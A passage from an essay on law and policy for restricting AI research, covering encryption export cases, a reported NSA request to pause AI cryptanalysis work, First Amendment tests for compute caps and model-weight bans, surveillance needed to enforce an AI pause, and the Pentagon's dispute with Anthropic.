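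Junger's victory was limited. The court applied a test more lenient to the government than the one used in Bernstein's case, because code does things as well as expressing ideas. It accepted that national security might outweigh Junger's interest in publishing, but because the rules had changed, it sent the case back without deciding that question.

Under the new rules of January 2000, anyone could post encryption source code publicly after emailing the government a copy or the web address. Companies could export most consumer products after a single review. The lawsuits helped bring this about, as did software companies that were losing sales to foreign rivals. In 2021 the government dropped the email requirement for most published code.

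The old controls were meant to help the NSA read foreign messages, but they still left Americans open to criminals 15 years after they ended. To get permission to export, companies had built deliberately weak encryption into their products, and many websites never removed it. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could make a browser and a website use the weak version, then break the key within hours for about $100 of rented computing.

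### An article about the hydrogen bomb

The government's best precedent for stopping a technical publication involves hydrogen bombs, a far more dangerous subject than encryption. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how these bombs work. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public documents and interviews. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which treats such designs as secret no matter who comes up with them.

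Eight years earlier the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Judge Robert Warren said that case was different because it concerned history and because Congress had passed no law allowing an injunction against the newspapers. He conceded that Morland's article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner. He blocked publication because he reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would damage free speech, while wrongly allowing it might lead to everyone's death.

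Six months later a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, containing much of the same information. The government dropped its case and *The Progressive* published the article. No appeals court ruled on the injunction, so it is still unclear whether the government may constitutionally stop private citizens from publishing what they have worked out for themselves.

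Warren's reasoning is a small-scale version of the precautionary argument for restricting AI, and both could justify almost any ban. He also compared publishing the information with keeping it secret, although a determined amateur could already find it. At least two people had done so, and the government could not know how many others had. Anyone trying to hide an AI training method or a mathematical attack faces the same uncertainty.

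### The request to pause

The companies' talks with the government about encryption began in the summer of 2026, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that their models were advancing unexpectedly fast on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

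The NSA then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt this research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarised in Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026). A Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), says the agency also asked Google. One source said Anthropic paused in October, and both said Google's work had practically stopped in November. VandeHei is less sure that every company complied.

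The NSA has neither confirmed nor denied making the request. On 8 December it said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and was helping the companies resist foreign spies (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). But it did not say whether it had asked for a pause (DiMolfetta, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, 2026).

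In a joint statement published on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some encryption that protects the internet. The weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the government's new post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics to withstand attack by future quantum computers. The companies announced no pause, but they had told the government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods. They said they would move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years early.

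They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. In the same paragraph, they promised safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption, though those safeguards will slow other people's legitimate research.

Anthropic's version arrived three days later. Its usage policy now forbids customers to use Claude to develop "novel or improved methods to break widely used cryptography", according to Paul Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (2026). He adds that the rule covers every customer, including those whom Anthropic has already vetted for security work. Anthropic concedes that its filters may block the design of new encryption and some number theory, but expects them to affect fewer than 0.006% of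 sessions with its Opus model. That percentage is a poor measure of the burden on cryptographers. They account for so few sessions that the filters could block most of the field's work on attacks and still meet the estimate.

The NSA is considering rules that would go further, according to the Reuters report. Researchers at AI companies would need security clearances for sensitive encryption work, commercial users would face limits on finding weaknesses, and the NSA would see any significant discovery first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

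### What publication did for HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme. A digital signature lets a computer check that a software update comes from its maker. The maker signs the update with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with a public key. Nobody should be able to work out the private key from the public one. HAWK was a candidate for the new post-quantum standards and had survived two years of expert review.

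In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic announced that its model Mythos Preview had found a better attack on HAWK. The model worked with one researcher for about 60 hours and used about $100,000 of computing. The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the attacker's work, so going from 128 bits to 64 makes an attack about 18 billion billion times easier. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026).

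No product used HAWK yet, so nobody lost anything. If Anthropic had kept the attack secret, HAWK might have become a standard and been built into phones, cars and bank systems. Anyone who later found the same weakness could have forged software updates for all of them. Publication also let other people check the claim. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that an attack of this kind is easy to verify, because anyone can run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the key. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Green writes that there could not be a better time for AI to become good at breaking encryption, because the world is still choosing its new schemes.

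The case for publishing immediately is weaker when people already depend on the broken system. In early 2017 Czech researchers found a flaw in the way a German company's security chips generated keys. They told the company in February and continued their research, but waited until October to tell the public. Estonia, which used the chips in about 760,000 identity cards, could then replace the affected keys.

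Goldwasser (2026), who won the Turing Award for helping to put cryptography on firm mathematical foundations, makes the same distinction in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*. She welcomes coordination between AI companies, security agencies and researchers, and accepts that they need time to fix deployed systems before details are published. But she objects to slowing discovery, because nobody can assume that mathematical results will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Her company sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest, but many cryptographers without one agree with her. In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, written for a Washington think tank, Castro (2026) argues that limits on finding weaknesses would leave both the public and the government more exposed.

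The best argument for a pause is that the secret findings of the autumn would take much longer to repair than the July attack on HAWK, because moving the whole internet to new encryption will take years. A foreign intelligence service can record encrypted messages now and read them once it obtains an attack, and no later repair will protect those messages. A discovery can also be stolen once a company writes it down, and American officials fear that China would steal it. OpenAI's Sam Altman, whose company the rules would restrict, said that the government was right to reserve decisions about code-breaking research for itself.

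The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the plan would fail because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". The NSA needs that monopoly only until people replace the old encryption, but even that will probably take too long. One of the Reuters sources said that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. Even if the gap is a year, many systems will still use the old encryption when Chinese models catch up. The pause would also stop the American research that could show people which systems to replace first.

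### Three kinds of AI restriction

How strictly American judges review a law depends partly on whether it restricts speech or conduct. A law about ordinary conduct needs only a rational purpose. A law that restricts speech as a side effect faces intermediate scrutiny, under which the government must show an important goal and a burden no greater than necessary. A law that targets speech for its content faces strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling goal and the least restrictive means, and most laws fail it. No US appeals court has applied these tests to a limit on training or releasing AI, so the table gives predictions.

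| Restriction | What a court would probably see | Likely test | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training computation | Conduct | Rational purpose, or intermediate scrutiny at most | Whether training a model is a step in creating speech |
| Ban on publishing a training method | Speech | Strict scrutiny, plus the presumption against prior restraint if authors need permission | Whether a risk of mass death justifies an exception |
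| Ban on releasing model weights | A mixture | Intermediate scrutiny, or strict if the ban depends on a model's opinions | Whether numbers that nobody can read communicate anything |

A compute cap is the easiest of the three for a government to defend in court. It applies equally to protein models and chatbots, and officials can enforce it without reading anything. A developer's best argument against it would rest on *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on ink and paper. AI companies could argue that limiting their computing power can silence them, as taxing ink can silence a newspaper. The tax also exempted small users, so it fell on only a few large papers, just as a compute threshold falls on a few large companies. But a compute cap would target a danger that grows with computation rather than single out the press, as Minnesota's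 tax did, so a court would probably uphold it unless Congress exempted models whose answers it liked.

A ban on publishing a training method would face much stronger legal objections. A paper that explains how to train a model more cheaply is plainly speech, and the ban would restrict it because of its content. If researchers had to submit papers for approval, as they might under the draft treaty's research ban, the rule would also need the safeguards that were missing in Bernstein's case. Current export rules avoid this conflict by exempting published work.

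The government could cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving expert advice to listed terrorist groups, even advice on peaceful methods. That ruling might support a law against advising a particular hostile laboratory. It offers little support for a ban on publishing to everyone, because the court stressed that people remained free to speak independently of the groups. Eugene Volokh, a leading free speech scholar, argued in 2005 that the law should generally protect information with both good and bad uses, but might make an exception for extraordinarily serious harms such as nuclear or biological attack. A better training algorithm probably wouldn't fit that exception, because many other people would have to make decisions before it contributed to an attack. Restricting instructions for making a virus more contagious would be much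 easier to justify.

Scholars disagree most about model weights. Alan Rozenshtein of the University of Minnesota argued in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute them. Programmers write source code and read each other's, but a machine sets the weights and no person can read them. In this they resemble object code, which the judges in *Bernstein* did not rule on. Civil liberties groups reply that researchers publish weights so that others can study and build on their work, and that few people can read a musical score either. This argument is stronger for a university releasing a model with a paper than for a company releasing a product.

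*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is probably the closest case. A magazine posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. A federal appeals court in New York accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order to remove it, because the law targeted what the program did when run. A ban on releasing models that can break into computers could survive a court challenge for the same reason, but a ban on models that spread "extremist ideas" probably would not, since the harm would come from what people read.

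Protection for weights may also depend on whether a model's answers are speech. Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in 2023 that the First Amendment protects those answers, mainly because users have a right to receive information. Peter Salib has argued the opposite, as did Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy in the *Stanford Law Review* in 2025. Austin and Levy argued that a person speaks only when they know what they are saying, and a developer doesn't know what its model will answer. In May 2025 a Florida judge, hearing a suit over a teenager's suicide, declined to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's words were speech, but she let the company assert its users' First Amendment rights. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court took up the question.

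The Supreme Court's TikTok ruling of January 2025 favours the government. The law at issue required the app's Chinese owner to sell it. The justices assumed that the law affected speech, applied intermediate scrutiny, and unanimously upheld it because of the data that China could collect. Since they accepted the loss of a service with 170 million American users on that ground, judges would probably consider carefully any evidence that a model helps people make weapons.

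### How European law differs

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows limits on expression if they are prescribed by law and necessary in a democratic society, for example for national security. European judges ask whether a limit is proportionate rather than sorting laws into fixed levels of scrutiny. They examine prior restraints with special care but do not presume them invalid. In the *Spycatcher* case of 1991, the European Court of Human Rights accepted Britain's early ban on newspaper reports of a former spy's memoirs, but not its continuation after the book had come out in the United States.

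A Dutch case shows how export controls can affect scientists. Ron Fouchier led one of the two teams that made bird flu spread between ferrets. In 2012 the Dutch government told him that he needed an export licence before he could publish the paper in an American journal. He applied under protest and received one. A court upheld the requirement in 2013, finding that EU export law's exemption for basic research did not cover his work. An appeals court set that judgment aside in 2015, but only because Fouchier already had his licence and so had nothing left to gain from the case. An American court would probably have scrutinised the requirement much more strictly.

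### What the NSA could require

The NSA's legal authority to impose its rules is unclear (Democracy Now!, *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech*, 2026). Outside the field of nuclear weapons, officials can generally classify only information that the government owns, controls or commissions, which excludes a company's own mathematics. The government can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret, but companies don't have to apply for patents on their attacks.

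Security clearances would be a way around this. People who receive one sign a promise to protect secrets, and some agencies also require employees to submit their writing for review. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced that requirement against a former CIA officer whose book contained no classified information. If researchers needed clearances to work on encryption, the government could obtain by contract much of the control over publication that it failed to keep through licensing in the 1990s. Foreign researchers would be affected most, because they generally can't get clearances. One of the Reuters sources said that some might lose access to their own work.

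For now, the companies' cooperation protects the NSA from most lawsuits. The First Amendment doesn't restrict private companies, so a company may refuse to discuss encryption with its customers. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that officials may not coerce a private business into suppressing someone else's speech. But a month later, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, it dismissed a suit by social media users who could not show that officials, rather than the platforms, had caused their losses. A mathematician whose proof Claude refuses to check would have the same difficulty, and the secrecy of the talks would make it worse. Anthropic itself could bring a stronger case, but VandeHei reports that the administration has already rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and a company that needs the government's goodwill has reason not to sue.

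The NSA's record gives mixed support for letting it see discoveries first. In the 1970s it helped strengthen a widely used American cipher against a kind of attack that academics did not publish until about 1990. But an agency that both protects systems and breaks into them will sometimes prefer to leave a weakness in place. The NSA kept a serious flaw in Windows secret for more than five years so that it could use the flaw for spying. Someone stole the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw and published it in April 2017. A month later criminals used the tool in the WannaCry attack. Microsoft had already released a fix, but the attack still spread to more than 200,000 computers and disrupted British hospitals.

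The rule of January 2000 is a better model for a first look, because it gave the NSA notice of new code without the power to block it. A rule for AI companies could require one that found a weakness in deployed encryption to notify the agency and wait, say, 30 days before publishing. If the agency wanted longer, it would have to persuade a judge, as *Freedman* requires of film censors. The company could continue its research in the meantime, and it could immediately publish findings about schemes that nobody uses yet, such as HAWK. Thirty days would be far too short to replace encryption that billions of devices depend on, so the most dangerous findings would go before a judge, as Morland's article did.

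## Surveillance and political dissent

People under secret surveillance often can't challenge it in court because, unlike a scientist ordered not to publish, they don't know what the government is doing to them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a wiretapping law because the lawyers, journalists and campaigners who brought it could not show that the government was listening to them. Some opponents of a long halt to AI development expect that enforcing one would eventually require watching nearly everyone, and that governments would use this power against their critics.

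### Bostrom's urn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument for surveillance on that scale. In *The vulnerable world hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones do both good and harm. A black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. Nobody has drawn one so far, but that may be luck, and no ball can be put back because "we can invent but we cannot un-invent" (Bostrom, reprinted in The Next Web, 2019).

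Bostrom illustrates a black ball by supposing that anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home from glass, metal and a battery. Almost nobody would want to destroy a city, but among billions of people a few would. He hypothesises that if invention continues, some technology will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments first become much better at cooperating with each other and at stopping individuals before they act.

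Nick Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* describes a hypothetical way to stop individuals from doing forbidden work. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that transmit all the time. Software would look for signs of forbidden work and alert a human officer, who could question the wearer through the tag or send the police. *Total Surveillance may be necessary to save humanity*, a summary of the paper, puts the cost at $140 per tag, or less than 1% of world output in total. Tags for the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019 would cost about $1.1 trillion, which governments could afford. That is 1.2% of world output at market exchange rates and about 0.8% after adjusting for differences in prices.

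Bostrom doesn't recommend building this system. He treats his hypothesis as an open question and argues that the more likely it is to be true, the more reason there is to expand surveillance and strengthen global government. He also discusses several considerations that could outweigh this reason, including the danger that a despot would take control of the system.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies to identify the dangerous ones in advance. Governments could then restrict a few lines of research and leave everyone else alone. But a map drawn in 1930 would have lacked its most important entry, nuclear fission, which chemists did not discover until 1938. An accurate map would also help anyone looking for a weapon.

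Building frontier AI takes tens of thousands of chips, so it is not yet like the home-made bomb in Bostrom's argument. That argument supports watching individuals only if one person could build a dangerous system with equipment that ordinary people own.

### From a pause to a police state

In the 2023 debate over a pause, Matthew Barnett argued, with some uncertainty, that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably need a world government and a police force to suppress what most people now regard as free speech. By one estimate, the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²⁴ in a person's first 30 years. Engineers may eventually build AI that learns as much with as little computation, and 10²⁴ FLOP cost only about $1 million when he wrote. A ban that made hardware ten times as expensive would gain about a decade, because the price of computing halves every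 two or three years, and small teams would keep finding better algorithms in the meantime.

He compares AI with tax havens. Governments have tried for years to stop small countries from attracting money with low taxes, but havens persist because they gain so much. A country that ignored an AI ban might gain far more. But the comparison is weaker while chips are scarce, because an AI haven needs thousands of chips that a handful of manufacturers can refuse to sell it, while a tax haven needs only a law and some banks.

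Nora Belrose, who opposed any pause in the same debate, considers permanent global tyranny an existential catastrophe in its own right. People have escaped many tyrannies by crossing a border, and foreign armies have defeated others, but a world government would have no border and no foreign enemies. Barnett also doubts that a pause would stay short, and put the chance of open-ended restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years at 10% to 50%. One of his examples is Germany, which suspended its oldest nuclear plants for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011. None of those plants restarted, and the country closed its last reactors in 2023.

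In a New York Times interview in June 2025, the investor Peter Thiel put the objection in religious terms, suggesting that the Antichrist would take over the world by talking constantly about existential risk and the need for regulation. He thinks people frightened of extinction will accept a world government to prevent it, and that this government is the greater danger. Fear has expanded surveillance before. After the attacks of September 2001, the NSA collected Americans' phone records in bulk for years, until a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that Congress had never authorised it. But Thiel co-founded Palantir, whose software helps police and intelligence agencies search personal data, and his interviewer asked whether the Antichrist might find such tools useful. Governments are acquiring them even though no pause on AI is in force.

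Barnett accepts that a police state would be better than an AI catastrophe if the catastrophe were clearly imminent. In 2023 he thought the arguments for expecting one were too abstract to justify a police state. The attack on Hugging Face made those arguments less abstract, though it hardly showed that a catastrophe was imminent. His argument is also about pauses that last decades, so it doesn't count against a pause that ends after a year.

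### When one chip is enough

Supporters of restrictions reply that inspectors can watch a few chip makers and data centers and leave individuals alone. Inspectors could do this at first, because a training run at the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP requires 290 H100 chips running for 100 days, and few people have that many.

But better algorithms would gradually weaken the cap. If the computation needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ ÷ 3⁵, or about 4 × 10²¹, after five years. One H100 could do that in about four months. The RTX 4090, a gaming card, has about a third of the H100's rated speed, so somebody with a gaming computer might train the same model in about a year, if the model fitted in the card's memory.

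Nobody knows the real rate, and the estimates given earlier run from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, partly because researchers measure different things. A later model can match an earlier one with little compute by training on the earlier model's answers, which raises the estimate if researchers count it as progress. The table shows how long it would be before a small machine could match today's 10²⁴ FLOP run with about four months of training. The 10-fold row is only an illustration.

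| Yearly fall in the computation needed | 16 H100s, the most the draft treaty leaves unmonitored | One H100 | One H100, with research at a tenth of its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.5 years | 5 years | 50 years |
| 10-fold | 1.2 years | 2.4 years | 24 years |
| 60-fold | 8 months | 1.3 years | 13 years |

The last column uses the cautious end of Scher's guess about a research ban. Scher made that guess assuming that people rather than AI systems do the research.

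The other columns may be too pessimistic about small machines. In late 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT reported that most of the efficiency gains they could explain between 2012 and 2023 came from a change of method that helps mainly in large training runs, and that small models had improved far more slowly than earlier estimates implied.

The timing also depends on how capable a model must be to be dangerous. Anyone can already download models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, so governments would have little reason to search homes for people training equally capable ones. If the danger begins with models that take 10²⁷ FLOP to train today, it would be about 11 years at the 3-fold rate, or three years at the 60-fold rate, before one H100 could train such a model in four months.

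A research ban would make home computers less of a concern for decades, but governments would have to monitor scientists instead. Scher's proposed screening of AI systems could affect far more people than those scientists.

The reply to Barnett holds for a pause of a year or two, and probably for longer if only models well beyond today's are dangerous. After that, governments would have to monitor researchers, monitor individuals or let the limit stop working. A treaty could settle this in advance by permanently banning inspectors from monitoring clusters smaller than, say, 16 H100s, and accepting that the limit will eventually stop working. Anyone convinced that advanced AI would by default destroy civilization would refuse those terms.

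### Subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

Companies and officials have already pressured people who took a position on AI, although nobody has built a surveillance state to enforce an AI pause. On 19 August 2025 a man knocked on Tyler Johnston's door in Oklahoma with legal papers from OpenAI. Johnston is the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, according to Field's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (2025).

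OpenAI, which was fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk at the time, demanded documents about its own governance and investors. In a post quoted by Fortune (2025), Johnston wrote that he would happily have said he had no money from Musk, but that the company had asked him to name everyone he had talked to about its restructuring, including journalists and congressional offices.

A sheriff's deputy served a similar subpoena on Nathan Calvin as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Calvin is the general counsel of Encode, a three-person group that helped draft SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier developers. In an account that Mowshowitz reproduces in *OpenAI #15*, Calvin says OpenAI asked for all his private communications about the bill, which Newsom had not yet signed.

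OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denied trying to intimidate anyone. The Decoder reports that he told critics Encode had taken Musk's side in the lawsuit, that OpenAI wanted to know about conflicts of interest, and that using a sheriff's deputy was standard procedure. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. Calvin replied that Musk did not fund Encode and had nothing to do with the bill.

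Kwon's explanation accounts for the questions about money, since a company may reasonably ask whether its opponent is paying the groups that support him, but not for OpenAI's demand for Calvin's messages about a state safety bill. American courts can refuse such demands. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), the federal appeals court for California held that the First Amendment protected a campaign's private internal messages from disclosure to the other side in a civil lawsuit. But a group needs a lawyer to make that argument, and a one-person nonprofit may not be able to afford one. Johnston said that insurers later refused to cover The Midas Project because of news reports about the dispute.

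OpenAI used the ordinary powers of a party to a lawsuit, not powers created by a safety measure, and the people it targeted wanted more regulation of AI companies.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US government's action against Anthropic threatened much greater damage, and two courts have disagreed about whether it was legal. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It said Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and existing law had not been written for the kinds of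 surveillance AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. He made the designation formal on 3 March under two laws, so the dispute went to two courts.

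Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Officials had justified their actions in a single four-page memo, in which they complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and warned that it might disable Claude during a war. The evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The day after the designation, the official who wrote the memo told Amodei in an email about a new contract, "I think we are very close here."

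Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. But she struck down the label and blocked both the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. She also found that officials should have given Anthropic a chance to respond first.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The laws' wording explains part of the difference. The first law concerns what "an adversary" might do to subvert a military system, while the second covers anyone who might "manipulate" one. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took "manipulate" to mean little more than "control", without requiring bad intent. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had been concerned with "nefarious actors" who work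 by deception. CCIA, a technology industry association that had backed Anthropic in court, fears that a supplier could now count as a security risk for openly enforcing its own contract.

The two courts also disagreed about free speech, and the statutes don't explain that disagreement. The appeals court rejected the retaliation claim and thought the Pentagon had reasonably objected to Anthropic's limits on Claude, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reports that the same three judges had declined to suspend the designation in April, saying Anthropic had not shown that its speech was chilled. Lin asked instead whether such treatment would silence a person of ordinary firmness. More than 100 corporate customers had contacted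 Anthropic, many afraid of what might happen if they kept dealing with it.

Lin's account fits the record better. The Pentagon had a good reason to stop buying from a supplier whose terms it disliked, but it didn't need to forbid its contractors from buying Claude for unrelated work. Its best argument for the ban was that Anthropic could secretly build its own preferences into a future model before delivering it. But any AI company could do that, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind.

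The appeals court's ruling leaves Claude excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would grant the rehearing. Since 2018 the full court has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases.

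Officials used procurement laws that let the government exclude risky suppliers against Anthropic, which wanted limits on government surveillance. This fits poorly with Thiel's theory, since the company warning about catastrophe refused to help with mass surveillance. It also shows that a government can punish an AI company without an AI safety law or a shutdown statute.

The case should still worry anyone drafting such a statute. The appeals court read a loosely worded power broadly and deferred to the Pentagon on national security. Judges might well treat an order against a "serious and immediate danger" under the SAFE AI Act the same way, unless Congress lists the dangers that qualify.

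### Protesters and employees

San Francisco police have arrested members of Stop AI, a small protest group, for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices. Prosecutors charged several of them under ordinary laws such as trespass. Executives who call for a slowdown face pressure from the antitrust suit over their public statements.

Employees know more than protesters about what happens inside a company, and they can lose more by speaking. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise never to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI stopped threatening departing employees with the loss of their shares after the press reported the practice.

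California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees of frontier developers who report a danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can investigate it. Developers may not punish them for reporting or impose rules that prevent it. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The largest developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their response to the report.

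An employee who sues must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. This is a good rule for a dispute in which the company holds nearly all the records.

However, the protection covers only employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who happens to find a danger while speeding up training may have to rely on an older California law, which protects workers who report illegal conduct. The newer protection doesn't cover someone who goes to a newspaper, as Kokotajlo in effect did. It also doesn't help Calvin or Johnston, who never worked for OpenAI.

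SB 53 also helps outside critics by making large developers publish their safety plans and follow them. In February 2026, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own plan required, Fortune (2026) reports. OpenAI disagreed. Calvin, who by then was free to talk about his subpoena, read the plan and said its requirements didn't look ambiguous to him. Without the law, outsiders would have had much less to check OpenAI's conduct against.

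Outside evaluators embedded in AI companies are in a weaker position than the companies' own risk staff. A METR evaluator, for example, is not an employee of the developer, so SB 53 would apparently not protect her if the company ended her access after a critical report.
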